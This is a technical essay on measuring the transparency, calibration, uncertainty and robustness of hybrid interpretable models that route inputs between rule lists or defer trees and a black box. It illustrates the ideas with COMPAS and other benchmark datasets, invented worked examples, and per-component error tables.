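# Measuring the confidence, uncertainty and robustness of hybrid interpretable models

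## What hybrid interpretable models are and what has to be measured

A hybrid interpretable model combines two predictive models. The first is simple enough for a person to read in full, such as a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree. The second is a black box, such as a neural network or a large ensemble of trees, whose workings nobody can follow step by step. Each input goes to only one of the two, which makes the prediction. Designers hope that many inputs are easy enough for a few rules to handle about as well as the black box would. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, compared the arrangement to a hospital where a resident or nurse diagnoses the textbook cases and experienced doctors see the rest.

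Papers on these models usually report how often the whole model is right and what share of inputs the readable part handles. Someone who has to act on a single prediction also needs to know whether to believe the probability attached to it, which of the two parts produced it, and whether a slightly different input would have changed the answer.

### The prediction rule

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define a hybrid model as a triplet $\langle h_c, h_s, \Omega \rangle$. Here $\Omega$ is the covered region, meaning the set of inputs that the readable part handles; $h_s$ is that readable part, the interpretable component; and $h_c$ is the black box. For an input $x$ the model predicts

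$$
f(x) = \begin{cases} h_s(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega, \\ h_c(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

The router (some papers call it a gate) checks whether $x$ lies in $\Omega$. Inputs outside $\Omega$ make up the deferred region.

Ferry and colleagues give a small example from COMPAS, a dataset of 6,150 criminal offenders in Broward County, Florida. The task is to predict who will re-offend within two years. Three rules stand in front of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that pool their votes:

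```
if no prior crimes and age 30 or over:             no re-offence
else if more than 5 prior crimes and age 24-30:    re-offence
else if 1-3 prior crimes and age 30 or over:       no re-offence
else:                                              random forest decides
```

For a person aged 45 with two prior crimes, the first rule fails because the person has a record, and the second fails on both age and number of crimes. The third rule applies, so the model predicts no re-offence, and anyone can state the reason. For a person aged 27 with two prior crimes, all three rules fail, so the forest makes the prediction and no short explanation is available. The forest also makes the prediction for everyone under 24, whatever their record, because no rule covers that age group.

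In this model, as in most hybrids, the rules define the covered region through their conditions and give the predictions inside it through their conclusions.

Transparency is the share of inputs that the interpretable component handles. Wang proposed it as a new measure for hybrids. Formally it is the probability $C_\Omega = P(x \in \Omega)$, which an evaluator estimates on a dataset $S$ by counting:

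$$
\hat{C}_\Omega = \frac{|S \cap \Omega|}{|S|}.
$$

Transparency ranges from 0 for a pure black box to 1 for a fully readable model. The COMPAS model has a test transparency of 42.7% and a test accuracy of 68.1%. With a fifth of the records held out for testing, the rules handle about 525 of roughly 1,230 people and the forest handles the other 705 or so. The deferral rate, one minus transparency, is 57.3%.

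Transparency depends on the population as well as the model. If a court applied these rules to a younger group of offenders, transparency would fall even though the rules were the same. Transparency also measures only how many inputs the rules handle, so a list of forty rules can score higher than a list of three, which people would find far easier to read. Training methods therefore penalise the size of the interpretable component separately.

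### Which part learns first

Ferry and colleagues write the general training goal as a sum of three penalties:

$$
\frac{\text{errors on } S}{|S|} + \lambda K + \beta \, \frac{|S \setminus \Omega|}{|S|}.
$$

$K$ is the complexity of the interpretable component (for instance, the number of rules), and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the penalties for complexity and deferral. The first term counts wrong predictions. No term depends on predicted probabilities, so training can minimize the total and still leave either component's confidence badly miscalibrated.

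The developer has to choose which component to train first. In the older order, the black box learns from the whole training set, and an algorithm then searches for rules to put in front of it. The search can use the black box's errors on the training set to place rules where they correct those errors. The black box can't adapt to the rules, because it was trained before they existed. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, point out that the search needs only the inputs, the black box's outputs and the true labels, so the owner of a confidential model can keep its details private.

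This order is a problem for measurement because a black box often scores better on its training data than on new data. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* that a hybrid may defer mainly where the black box has overfitted, because no simple model can match its training score there.

Ferry and colleagues introduced the reverse order, in which the rules are learned first and fix the covered region. The black box then trains on the full dataset, with a weight proportional to $e^{\alpha}$ on each deferred example and to 1 on each covered one. A mistake on a deferred example therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as one on a covered example at $\alpha = 1$, and about 7.4 times as much at $\alpha = 2$. This lets the black box specialise in the inputs it will receive, though with few such inputs a high $\alpha$ can make it overfit. Because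 the split is final before the black box is trained, neither component can correct the other's errors. Training both together would avoid having to choose an order, but Ferry and colleagues left that to future work.

Several algorithms implement these ideas. Wang's Hybrid Rule Set uses one set of rules for positive predictions and another for negative ones, and sends inputs that match neither set to the black box. Wang and Lin added a version that uses a linear model instead of rules. HybridCORELS, from Ferry and colleagues, searches for a provably optimal rule list subject to a minimum transparency that the user sets. It has a version for each training order, and the rules-first version produced the COMPAS model.

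*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) introduced Companion Rule List, which orders its rules so that a user can stop after any of them and hand the remaining inputs to the black box. One training run therefore yields several hybrids of increasing transparency. In the original design, the user may also choose between the rule and the black box for each covered input, and so partly decides which model makes the prediction. Pan and colleagues say the rules compete with the black box and replace it locally, so on their account a rule should be tested against the true outcome rather than for agreement with the black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) instead describes the rules as surrogates that approximate the black box.

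Defer trees are decision trees in which each leaf either gives a label or defers, passing the input to another model. Heile and colleagues chain several of them, so that an input reaches the black box only after every tree has deferred it. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) presents three ways to build a single defer tree. The simplest is to grow an ordinary tree and then switch some of its leaves to deferral.

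### Other models that share the name

Researchers also use "hybrid" for models without this either-or structure. A concept bottleneck model first maps every raw input, such as a photograph of a bird, to concepts that people can name, and then predicts the label from those concepts. Neural-symbolic systems combine a neural network with symbolic knowledge, such as an expert's rules, and the two parts typically work jointly on the same input. Neither design has a covered region by default, so transparency in the sense above does not apply, and researchers have to test the concepts or the rules instead.

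These designs can be combined. Schwartz and colleagues placed a decision tree after a concept stage and let it defer to a black box that uses the raw image. The tree made readable decisions from the concepts on 57% of a bird-image dataset.

### Confidence, calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

Confidence is the probability a model attaches to its own prediction being right. In the COMPAS model, the forest's confidence can come from its trees' votes. The rules return only a label, so their confidence has to be constructed, and the obvious source is the training data. Suppose the third rule captured 600 training records and 420 of those people did not re-offend. The rule then gets a confidence of 420/600, or 0.70, for everyone it captures. These figures are invented, as are the other probabilities for this model below.

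Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct predictions. For a perfectly calibrated model,

$$
P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.
$$

If the third rule gives a probability of 0.70 but is right for only 60% of new people, it is overconfident by ten percentage points. Complex models can also be confidently wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows an image classifier that misidentified two photographs and assigned probabilities of 83% and 88% to its wrong answers.

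Calibration concerns groups of predictions. To explain why a single prediction is uncertain, researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself. Of two people aged 45 with two prior crimes, one may re-offend and the other not, and more data on age and prior crimes would not help tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data or the wrong model. Suppose the second COMPAS rule, which covers a narrow group, captured only 40 training records, of which 28 were re-offenders. Its confidence would also be 0.70, but that estimate would be much less reliable, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the rule with 600 records.

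The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often call irreducible, can shrink when someone measures additional features. In a hybrid, a COMPAS rule uses two features while the forest can use them all, so the forest may partly predict variation that looks like noise when only the rule's two features are considered. Whether to call that variation noise or a limitation of the rule depends on which features one takes as given.

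Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is, a problem raised in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, illustrates the conflict with a belief split between two possibilities, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined by disagreement between candidate models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many candidates remain, because only two are left. A reported value for "epistemic uncertainty" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

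### Robustness

Robustness is how far the input, the data distribution or the training run can change before the model's behaviour changes. A technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no test could establish. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a usable definition has to specify both what should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. For a hybrid, this could mean that the label, the confidence or the route stays the same despite a typing error in the record, deliberate manipulation, a new population or retraining.

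The third rule captures a 45-year-old with three prior crimes. If a clerk finds a fourth conviction, no rule applies and the forest makes the prediction instead. This is a route flip, meaning that a different component handles the input, whether or not the label changes.

Stability is also a weaker property than robustness. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) calls a prediction stable if it does not change, and robust if it is also correct. For example, a model that predicts "no re-offence" for everyone is perfectly stable but useless.

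Confidence and robustness are different properties, as the COMPAS rules show. The prediction for the person of 45 with two prior crimes has a confidence of only 0.70, but it is stable, because it would not change if the true age were 40 or 55, or if one or both convictions were clerical errors. The prediction for someone aged 27 with six prior crimes would be less stable even if the second rule's confidence were 0.90, because with one fewer conviction the rule would no longer apply and a different model would make the prediction.

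Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, give a formula that makes the gap exact for one family of classifiers, those that model the joint probability of features and class. They ask what fraction of the learned distribution one could replace with an arbitrary other distribution before the predicted class changes. The answer is

$$
r = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = P(\hat{c}, x) - \max_{c \neq \hat{c}} P(c, x),
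$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted class. Since $P(c,x) = P(c \mid x)\,P(x)$, the quantity $\Delta$ is the model's ordinary margin of confidence multiplied by how common the input is. Say a model is 95% to 5% sure about a combination of features that occurs once in a thousand cases. Then $\Delta = 0.90 \times 0.001 = 0.0009$. For a combination that occurs once in ten, with the model only 60% to 40% sure, $\Delta = 0.20 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. The less confident prediction can withstand more than twenty times as much error in the model.

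Some evidence suggests that the difference is useful in practice. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) reports that wrong predictions on a breast cancer dataset tended to be both uncertain and fragile, but neither score determined the other. On most of fourteen datasets, a ranking that combined the two scores was the best or close to the best at putting likely errors first. The gains were usually small, and the classifiers were naive Bayes models with no router. The result is a reason to measure both properties in a hybrid, but it gives little indication of how much the second measurement would add.

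### Where doubt can enter

Uncertainty about a hybrid's prediction can come from the rule, the black box or the router. A rule gives everyone it captures the same label and the same confidence. The first COMPAS rule, for example, treats a 31-year-old and a 70-year-old with no record alike, although their true risks may differ greatly.

The black box's overall test score may not reflect how it performs on the inputs deferred to it. Heile and colleagues report that its test error on those inputs can be more than ten times the simple model's error on the rest. Part of that gap is expected because the hard cases are deferred, but the part that comes from overfitting is a fault.

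The router is the easiest of the three to overlook because a questionable route may not produce a wrong label. Ferry and colleagues illustrate four hybrids that make identical predictions at every point but have different covered regions, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Retraining can also change the routes while leaving accuracy similar. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compared many hybrids of similarly high accuracy and found that some people's access to a readable decision depended on which model the developer happened to keep.

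Deferral is a poor sign of uncertainty. Schwartz and colleagues explain that in the related field of learning to defer, a model hands over a case when it is uncertain, to avoid mistakes. The COMPAS router, however, does not use probabilities. It sends a 22-year-old with no record to the forest because no rule fits, and the forest may then make its prediction with high confidence.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

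The word "coverage" is used inconsistently throughout this literature. In work on hybrids it refers to rules, but usage still varies. Wang says that a rule covers an input that satisfies its conditions, so two rules can cover the same input, whereas Pan and colleagues credit each input only to the first rule it satisfies. Jabbar Zare and colleagues call the share of a group that the rules handle its "interpretability coverage", and Schwartz and colleagues call the deferred share "uncoverage".

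In selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, coverage is the share of predictions left after rejecting the least confident ones. Detavernier and De Bock plot their results against the rejection rate, which is one minus coverage.

Work on prediction sets has yet another use. Instead of one label, such a method outputs a set of labels $C(X)$, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman define marginal coverage as a guarantee that the set contains the true answer often enough:

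$$
P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \geq 1 - \delta,
$$

with $\delta$ a small tolerated error rate.

A single model can have three different figures that are all called "coverage" under different conventions. The COMPAS hybrid, for example, might handle 42.7% of people by rule, keep 80% of its predictions after rejecting the least confident fifth, and output sets that contain the true answer 90% of the time. Separate names remove the ambiguity: transparency for the share of people handled by rules, acceptance rate for the share of predictions kept, and coverage only for how often a set or interval contains the true answer.

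## Why overall accuracy is not enough, and how to break it down by component

Published evaluations of hybrid models mostly report overall accuracy and transparency, and plot one against the other. Wang and Lin introduced this plot and called it the "efficient frontier". Training hybrids with different penalties on deferral produces a range of models between the black box alone and a fully readable model, so the curve shows how much accuracy a developer gives up for each gain in transparency.

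How much accuracy falls as transparency increases varies a lot between datasets. When Wang and Lin predicted incomes from US census data, accuracy stayed almost flat until the readable part handled about half the people. On a survey about juvenile delinquency, accuracy even rose slightly as transparency approached 80%, then fell quickly. On data about shopping coupons and police stops, accuracy declined steadily.

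### Results on accuracy and transparency

Ferry and colleagues drew frontiers for Hybrid Rule Set, Companion Rule List and both versions of HybridCORELS. They used COMPAS and two larger datasets. Adult Income covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than \$50,000. ACS Employment covers 203,358 people in Texas in 2018, and the task is to predict who has a job. They paired each method with three kinds of black box and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. On Adult Income and ACS Employment, HybridCORELS matched the accuracy of the black box alone at a transparency of about 0.7, whichever black box they used. On COMPAS, the rules-first version was more accurate than the black box alone at intermediate transparency. They attributed this to regularisation, because a few simple rules are less able to fit noise than a forest is.

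In the broadest comparison so far, Heile and colleagues tested their multistage defer trees on 25 datasets, using XGBoost as the black box. XGBoost builds an ensemble of trees one after another. When the multistage trees deferred about 40% of inputs, they came within 2 percentage points of XGBoost's accuracy on all 25 datasets. Every earlier hybrid method had to defer more than half of the inputs to do the same.

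The hybrid needed much less deferral on many datasets. With deferral capped at 25%, it matched XGBoost at 91.0% on Californian house prices, though on the Rl dataset it reached 79.7% against XGBoost's 82.8%. Some of the 25 datasets are also easy tests for a hybrid. On COMPAS, a single tree that never deferred scored 67.3% and XGBoost scored 67.6%, so any sensible hybrid would score within 2 points of XGBoost.

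Some researchers report one point per method instead of a curve. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, chose the largest model whose validation error stayed within half a percentage point of the black box's. Schwartz and colleagues object that this rule compares two methods at different transparencies. On a spam dataset, for example, Frost and colleagues' rule list was slightly less accurate than a tree but handled considerably more emails. Readers can tell which method is better, at least on these two measures, from a full frontier but not from a single point for each.

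Even a full frontier shows only overall accuracy on its vertical axis. It is a little odd that Wang and Lin report only the total error, because their training objective counts the errors of the positive rules, the negative rules and the black box separately before adding them up.

### Splitting the error between the components

Let $C$ be transparency, $e_s$ the error rate of the interpretable component on the covered region, and $e_c$ the error rate of the black box on the deferred region. The overall error rate is

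$$
e = C\,e_s + (1-C)\,e_c.
$$

Ferry and colleagues use this identity in a proof, but it also works as a reporting format. Many pairs of $e_s$ and $e_c$ give the same $e$.

Two invented hybrids, Models A and B, show how different those pairs can be. Each is tested on 1,000 cases, and its rules handle 700 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 70% | 70% |
| Errors by the rules (700 cases) | 35 (5%) | 77 (11%) |
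| Errors by the black box (300 cases) | 75 (25%) | 33 (11%) |
| All errors (1,000 cases) | 110 (11%) | 110 (11%) |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 89% |

The two models would occupy the same point on a frontier. But Model A's rules are wrong one time in twenty and its black box one time in four, while Model B's rules and black box have the same error rate. A reviewer who rechecked every case deferred to the black box could catch up to 75 of Model A's 110 errors but only 33 of Model B's.

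The models would also respond differently to a change in the population. Suppose the rules in both models handle only half the cases in a new population, and each component keeps its error rate. Model A's overall error rises to $0.5 \times 5\% + 0.5 \times 25\% = 15\%$, while Model B's stays at 11%. Constant error rates are a strong assumption, because the difficulty of the cases usually changes with the population too. But an evaluator needs the breakdown by component to make even this rough forecast.

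The better model depends on the use. A lender that passes every deferred application to a loan officer would probably choose A, because its automatic decisions are more reliable. A lender that acts on every output without review may prefer B, because no group of applicants faces a 25% error rate under that model.

Two real models show a similar pattern. Ferry and colleagues trained two rules-first hybrids on the same split of the ACS Employment data, both with a transparency of about 80%. Their overall accuracies were close, at 73.7% and 71.7%, but their black boxes' accuracies were 71.9% and 60.4%. If all these figures come from the same test data, the formula implies that the rules were about 74% accurate in both models, so the whole difference came from the fifth of cases deferred to the black box.

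This happened because the search for rules in the weaker hybrid rewarded them only for their own accuracy. It therefore left the black box most of the contradictory records, those of people with identical recorded features but different outcomes. No model that uses those features can predict all of these records correctly. In the stronger hybrid, the search penalized leaving such records to the black box.

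An evaluator can split the covered region further by rule. In the stronger hybrid, accuracy averaged 74% but ranged from 60.0% to 84.8% across individual rules. This split also separates the two kinds of mistake, since a rule that predicts "employed" can be wrong only about people without a job.

The error rate in each region should also be compared with that of a constant guess. In a thyroid dataset used by Schwartz and colleagues, 6.1% of patients have the disease, so predicting "healthy" for everyone would be right about 94% of the time. The random forest that served as the black box was right only 92.6% of the time. Similarly, if three quarters of the cases Model A defers had the same label, its black box would be no more accurate on them than a constant guess.

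### Harder cases or a worse black box

Heile and colleagues put single defer trees in front of a black box and break down the test error by region for nine datasets, averaging over five splits.

| Dataset | Tree's error where it predicts | Black box's error where the tree defers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pol | 0.07% | 6.56% | 6.5 |
| Phishing | 0.68% | 11.84% | 11.2 |
| Bike | 1.57% | 14.88% | 13.3 |
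| Churn | 3.04% | 14.16% | 11.1 |
| Wine | 4.67% | 19.49% | 14.8 |
| Jasmine | 13.97% | 32.39% | 18.4 |
| Rl | 16.57% | 24.34% | 7.8 |
| Heloc | 25.59% | 36.43% | 10.8 |
| COMPAS | 31.59% | 36.24% | 4.7 |

The black box's error rate was more than ten times the tree's on two of the nine datasets, Phishing and Pol. Ratios can mislead when the smaller error rate is close to zero. Pol has by far the largest ratio, above 90, but the second-smallest difference between the two error rates. Jasmine has the largest difference, with a ratio of only 2.3. It is therefore better to report both error rates than their ratio.

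Overfitting by the black box, which Heile and colleagues warn about, could explain part of these gaps. A defer tree is vulnerable to this because the algorithm chooses which leaves defer by comparing the tree's errors with the black box's on the same training records. The black box's errors may be misleadingly low on those records.

Their own experiments give this explanation only limited support. If misleading training errors were the main problem, more realistic ones should improve accuracy. Heile and colleagues tested this with out-of-fold predictions, where the prediction for each record comes from a black box trained without that record. Across six datasets, accuracy did not improve, and on most it fell slightly, for instance from 94.9% to 94.3% on Bike. The test used the full multistage method, which already corrects for overfitting, so it does not rule out a larger effect in the single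 trees in the table.

They also compared the original XGBoost with a version retrained to put more weight on deferred records and records near them. Both versions scored 88.0% on the deferred Phishing cases, with a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.3 to +0.2 points. We would expect this if the cases are simply hard for this kind of model, but the two versions could also share a fault because they use the same method.

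The table's two error columns describe different inputs, so an evaluator has to run both components on the same inputs to separate these explanations. The black box can always make predictions for the covered region, but the interpretable component may have no output for the deferred region, in which case the evaluator has to supply a fallback. For a defer tree, the fallback can be the most common training label in the deferring leaf. For a rule list, it can be a default label, which ordinary rule lists already have as their last line.

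Suppose that Model A's black box makes 28 errors on the 700 covered cases, and that a fallback label makes 105 errors on the 300 deferred ones. The error rates are then:

| Model A | Covered cases | Deferred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable component | 5% | 35% (fallback) |
| Black box | 4% | 25% |

Comparing figures within a column shows which component does better on the same cases. Comparing them along the black box's row shows how much harder the deferred cases are for one fixed model. The 20-point gap between A's two routes splits accordingly:

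$$
\underbrace{25 - 5}_{\text{gap between routes}} = \underbrace{(25 - 4)}_{\text{harder cases}} + \underbrace{(4 - 5)}_{\text{difference between models}} = 21 - 1.
$$

Harder cases therefore account for the whole gap. The black box is 10 points more accurate than the fallback on the deferred cases, so deferring them makes sense. If the fallback had made only 60 errors (20%) on those cases, it would have been more accurate than the black box, and deferral would have reduced both accuracy and transparency.

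To check for overfitting, the evaluator can fill in the same table for the training data. If the black box has a large advantage on deferred training cases but little or none on deferred test cases, the router has probably fit noise in the training data.

A black box's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases deferred to it. Schwartz and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset and a black box that is always right on one half of the inputs and guesses at random on the other, for an overall accuracy of 75%. A recorded feature shows which half an input belongs to, so a tree that splits on it can defer only where the black box is always right. The feature carries no information about the label, so an ordinary tree-growing algorithm has no basis for splitting on it. The algorithms that took deferral into account did clearly better.

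On 15 real datasets, the same algorithms had average scores within 0.6 points of each other. Schwartz and colleagues take this as a sign that black boxes are about equally accurate across most real data, but they leave measuring any unevenness directly to future work. The black-box row in the table above is a simple way to start measuring it.

### Recording routes and separating the data

Breaking accuracy down by component requires a log with one line per test case. Each line should include the true outcome, each component's prediction and any probability it gives, and the route. Recording the exact rule or leaf that made the prediction is useful because an evaluator can merge detailed routes later but cannot recover them from a total. For a multistage tree, the log should also show which stage made the prediction.

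The evaluator also needs four separate sets of data. Both components learn from the training set, which should also supply anything fixed beforehand, such as the cut-offs that turn ages into bands and the list of candidate rules. The selection set, usually called validation data, is for choosing the penalties, the type of black box and the level of transparency. The calibration set is for adjusting stated probabilities, if the developer adjusts them. The test set is only for the final figures. Ferry and colleagues split their data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, which was enough because they did not evaluate probabilities.

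Ferry and colleagues warn that a frontier chosen on validation data is too optimistic. A hybrid is on the frontier if no other candidate beats it on both accuracy and transparency, so a lucky score can help put it there. With 1,000 validation cases, the measured accuracy of a model that is truly 89% accurate has a standard error of about 1 point. Ferry and colleagues tried roughly 100 settings for each method that starts from a trained black box. If 100 hybrids all had a true accuracy of 89% and the random errors in their scores were independent, the best of them would score about 91.5% on average. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so the bias is smaller, but it still inflates the best score.

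To avoid this bias, they chose the frontier models using the validation data and then measured those same models again on the test data. Some points may then fall below others, and the evaluator should leave them there, because choosing a new best model from the test results would bring the bias back.

This problem affects transparency less because measuring transparency requires no labels. Ferry and colleagues found that test transparency stayed very close to training transparency. Heile and colleagues report that, with deferral capped at 25%, the average gap between training and test deferral rates was less than 1.5 points on every dataset they list. These results compare training and test data for the same trained model, and transparency can vary much more between training runs.

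Heile and colleagues used this to choose models. Without looking at the test labels, they discarded candidates that deferred too many test inputs, then picked the remaining one with the best validation accuracy. When they used the training deferral rate instead, the results were nearly the same except on one dataset of 108 records. Using the training rate is closer to practice, since a developer rarely has the future inputs.

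Schwartz and colleagues use the test data more heavily in their main score. They take the best hybrid that reaches each level of transparency on the test set, then average over all levels. This score is reasonable for comparing algorithms that all get the same treatment, but it may be too high as a forecast for one deployed model.

### How many deferred cases a test needs

The deferred region is often small, and its error rate is correspondingly uncertain. For an error rate $e$ measured on $n$ cases, an approximate 95% interval is

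$$
e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.
$$

This gives about ±5 points for Model A's black box, which has a 25% error rate on 300 cases. The rules' 5% error rate on 700 cases is more precise, at ±1.6 points. Model B's black box has an error rate of 11%, ±3.5 points. If the two models were tested on separate samples, the 14-point difference between their black boxes would have an interval of about ±6 points, so a test of this size is enough to tell the two black boxes apart.

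Raising transparency makes the remaining black-box decisions harder to check. At 95% transparency, the same 1,000 test cases would include only 50 deferred ones, and a measured error of 25% would have an interval of ±12 points, from 13% to 37%. To get back to ±5 points, the evaluator needs about 290 deferred cases. Since only one case in twenty is deferred, that requires about 5,800 test cases, whereas at 70% transparency 960 would be enough.

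The formula is also unreliable when there are very few errors. If a black box makes no errors in 50 cases, the formula gives an interval of ±0, although a black box with a true error rate of about 6% would have a one-in-twenty chance of making none. When there are few errors, the evaluator should use an exact binomial interval or Wilson's method, which avoid this problem.

The effect appears in published results. On Adult Income, Heile and colleagues estimated XGBoost's accuracy on deferred cases to be between 69.8% and 71.6%. Jasmine has only 2,984 records, and the chosen hybrids deferred about 6% of them, so the interval was wider, from 62% to 76%, even after pooling the deferred cases from five test splits.

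Finding a case's route doesn't require its true outcome, so an evaluator can avoid much of the labelling. At 95% transparency, one could run 5,800 unlabelled inputs through the router, obtain labels for the 290 or so deferred cases, and label only a sample of the rest. Deferred cases are then heavily over-represented in the labelled set, so its raw accuracy doesn't estimate the system's overall accuracy. The evaluator must calculate $e_s$ and $e_c$ separately and combine them using the transparency measured on all 5,800 inputs.

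Comparing both components on the same cases also takes less data. On the deferred Adult Income cases, the accuracy of each version of XGBoost had an interval of about ±0.9 points, but the interval for the difference between them was only ±0.3. It was narrower because the two versions made mostly the same mistakes, which cancel out when one accuracy is subtracted from the other.

### What the theoretical guarantees cover

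Ferry and colleagues prove a guarantee of the kind known as "probably approximately correct", which limits the chance that a trained model's true error exceeds a chosen level $\epsilon$. Let $M$ be the number of training examples, and let $|\mathcal{H}_c|$ and $|\mathcal{H}_s|$ be the numbers of black boxes and simple models that training can choose from. If the right covered region is known in advance, the chance of exceeding $\epsilon$ is at most

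$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{B} = {} & (1-|\mathcal{H}_c|)\,C^M + (1-|\mathcal{H}_s|)(1-C)^M \\
& + |\mathcal{H}_c|\big((1-C)e^{-\epsilon}+C\big)^M + |\mathcal{H}_s|\big(Ce^{-\epsilon}+1-C\big)^M,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $e$ in $e^{-\epsilon}$ is the mathematical constant and not an error rate. If training also has to find the region, the bound becomes a sum of such expressions over every candidate region.

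The third term usually matters most. It limits the chance that a bad black box fits all its training examples by luck, and it shrinks slowly when transparency is high because few examples reach the deferred region. Ferry and colleagues use small decision trees over 200 yes-or-no features as an example of simple models, and there are about $3 \times 10^{18}$ such trees. If there are a thousand times as many possible black boxes, the bound requires about 3,600 training examples at 70% transparency, and about 21,500 at 95%, to be 95% sure that the error is at most 5%.

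Although the theorem is about overall error, its proof bounds the chance that either component's error exceeds $\epsilon$ on its own region, so under the theorem's assumptions the guarantee also applies to each component's error.

Those assumptions are demanding because the examples must be independent draws from the population the model will face, and at least one candidate hybrid must make no errors. No model comes close to that on COMPAS, where the best ones get about a third of people wrong. Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in practice and that the bound is loose. The bound also depends on the true transparency, which one can only estimate.

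They use the bound mainly to predict qualitatively that some intermediate transparency generalises best. This "sweet spot" moves towards lower transparency when the black box is more complex and higher transparency when there is more data. The COMPAS results fit the prediction, but the authors advise developers to find the best level by experiment instead of calculating it.

Schwartz and colleagues prove a different kind of result, about how much accuracy their simplest method, which converts an ordinary tree, can lose. At any limit on deferral, its error exceeds that of the best possible defer trees by at most

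$$
\tfrac{1}{8}(1+2\epsilon)^2 + \delta + \alpha.
$$

Here $\epsilon$ is how far the ordinary tree falls short of the best tree that never defers, $\delta$ is the loss from switching the wrong leaves, and $\alpha$ measures how unevenly the black box's errors are spread. Even when all three are zero, the bound allows a loss of up to 12.5 percentage points, which is large compared with the differences in the experiments above. If the black box's errors are spread very unevenly, the bound guarantees nothing.

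An evaluator can calculate a lower bound on $\alpha$ from the log. Model A's black box makes 103 errors across all 1,000 cases. If these were spread evenly, about 31 would fall among the 300 deferred cases, but 75 of them are there. That is 44 more than expected, so $\alpha$ is at least 4.4 points, provided the method could have produced this division into regions.

The guarantees that Frost and colleagues mention in their title are for a hybrid with a rule list, and by "coverage" they mean transparency. They also stress that a rule should be a sufficient explanation, so that everyone with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Any rule list that makes its own predictions has this property by construction, so no test data is needed to establish it. A sufficient rule can still be inaccurate. The rules of Models A and B are equally sufficient, but B's are wrong more than twice as often.

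## Checking that stated confidence matches observed accuracy

A component that makes many errors can still be useful if its stated confidence reflects how often it is wrong. Model A's black box is wrong on a quarter of its cases. Users can allow for that if the model's stated confidence on the cases the black box handles is near 0.75, but not if it is 0.95. Checking this requires comparing each component's accuracy with its stated confidence.

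### Where each component's confidence comes from

A rule's confidence is usually its precision on the training data, as in the COMPAS example. If the rule captured $n$ cases and got $k$ right, its confidence is $k/n$.

This figure is unreliable when $n$ is small, since a rule that got five out of five right would state 1.0. Two standard corrections pull the estimate towards a prior guess. For two classes they are

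$$
\text{Laplace: } \frac{k+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{m-estimate: } \frac{k+mq}{n+m},
$$

where $q$ is the prior guess and $m$ is the number of imaginary cases it counts for. The Laplace correction turns five out of five into 0.86, but 500 out of 500 into 0.998.

Rule precision can also be too high because of how the algorithm chose the rule. A search that compares thousands of candidates tends to keep rules that did well on the training data by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the rules from RuleCOSI+, a method that replaces a tree ensemble with a short list of rules, had a stated probability of exactly 1.0. RuleCOSI+ doesn't produce a hybrid, but a hybrid's rules have the same problem if their confidence is raw training precision.

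One of the datasets records whether freezing treatment removed patients' warts. A RuleCOSI+ rule predicted success for patients aged 50 or under who had treatment within about eight months of onset. All 33 training patients who met these conditions were treated successfully, so the rule's stated confidence was 1.000. It was right for six of the seven held-out patients. Obregon's method kept the same rule but gave it a confidence of 0.956, by combining an m-estimate with a second estimate based on the rule's separate conditions. The one failure shows that 1.000 was too high, but seven patients are too few to show how far off 0.956 is.

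The direct check is to compare each rule's stated confidence with its accuracy on held-out cases. Only the cases that reach the rule should count, because earlier rules in the list will already have classified some of the cases that match its conditions. For RuleCOSI+ rules extracted from random forests, Obregon found that rules with fewer than ten held-out cases were overconfident by 19 percentage points on average. A rule with a small gap between confidence and accuracy can still predict poorly. In a similar check in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), one method's rules were so broad that their probabilities were very stable but their predictions were poor.

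A black box usually supplies its own probability. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that many studies have found classifiers to be overconfident. But the type of model is a poor guide to whether its probabilities are well calibrated. Lane also cites evidence that some recent neural networks are among the best calibrated models, and that logistic regression, a much simpler method, can be overconfident even with plenty of data.

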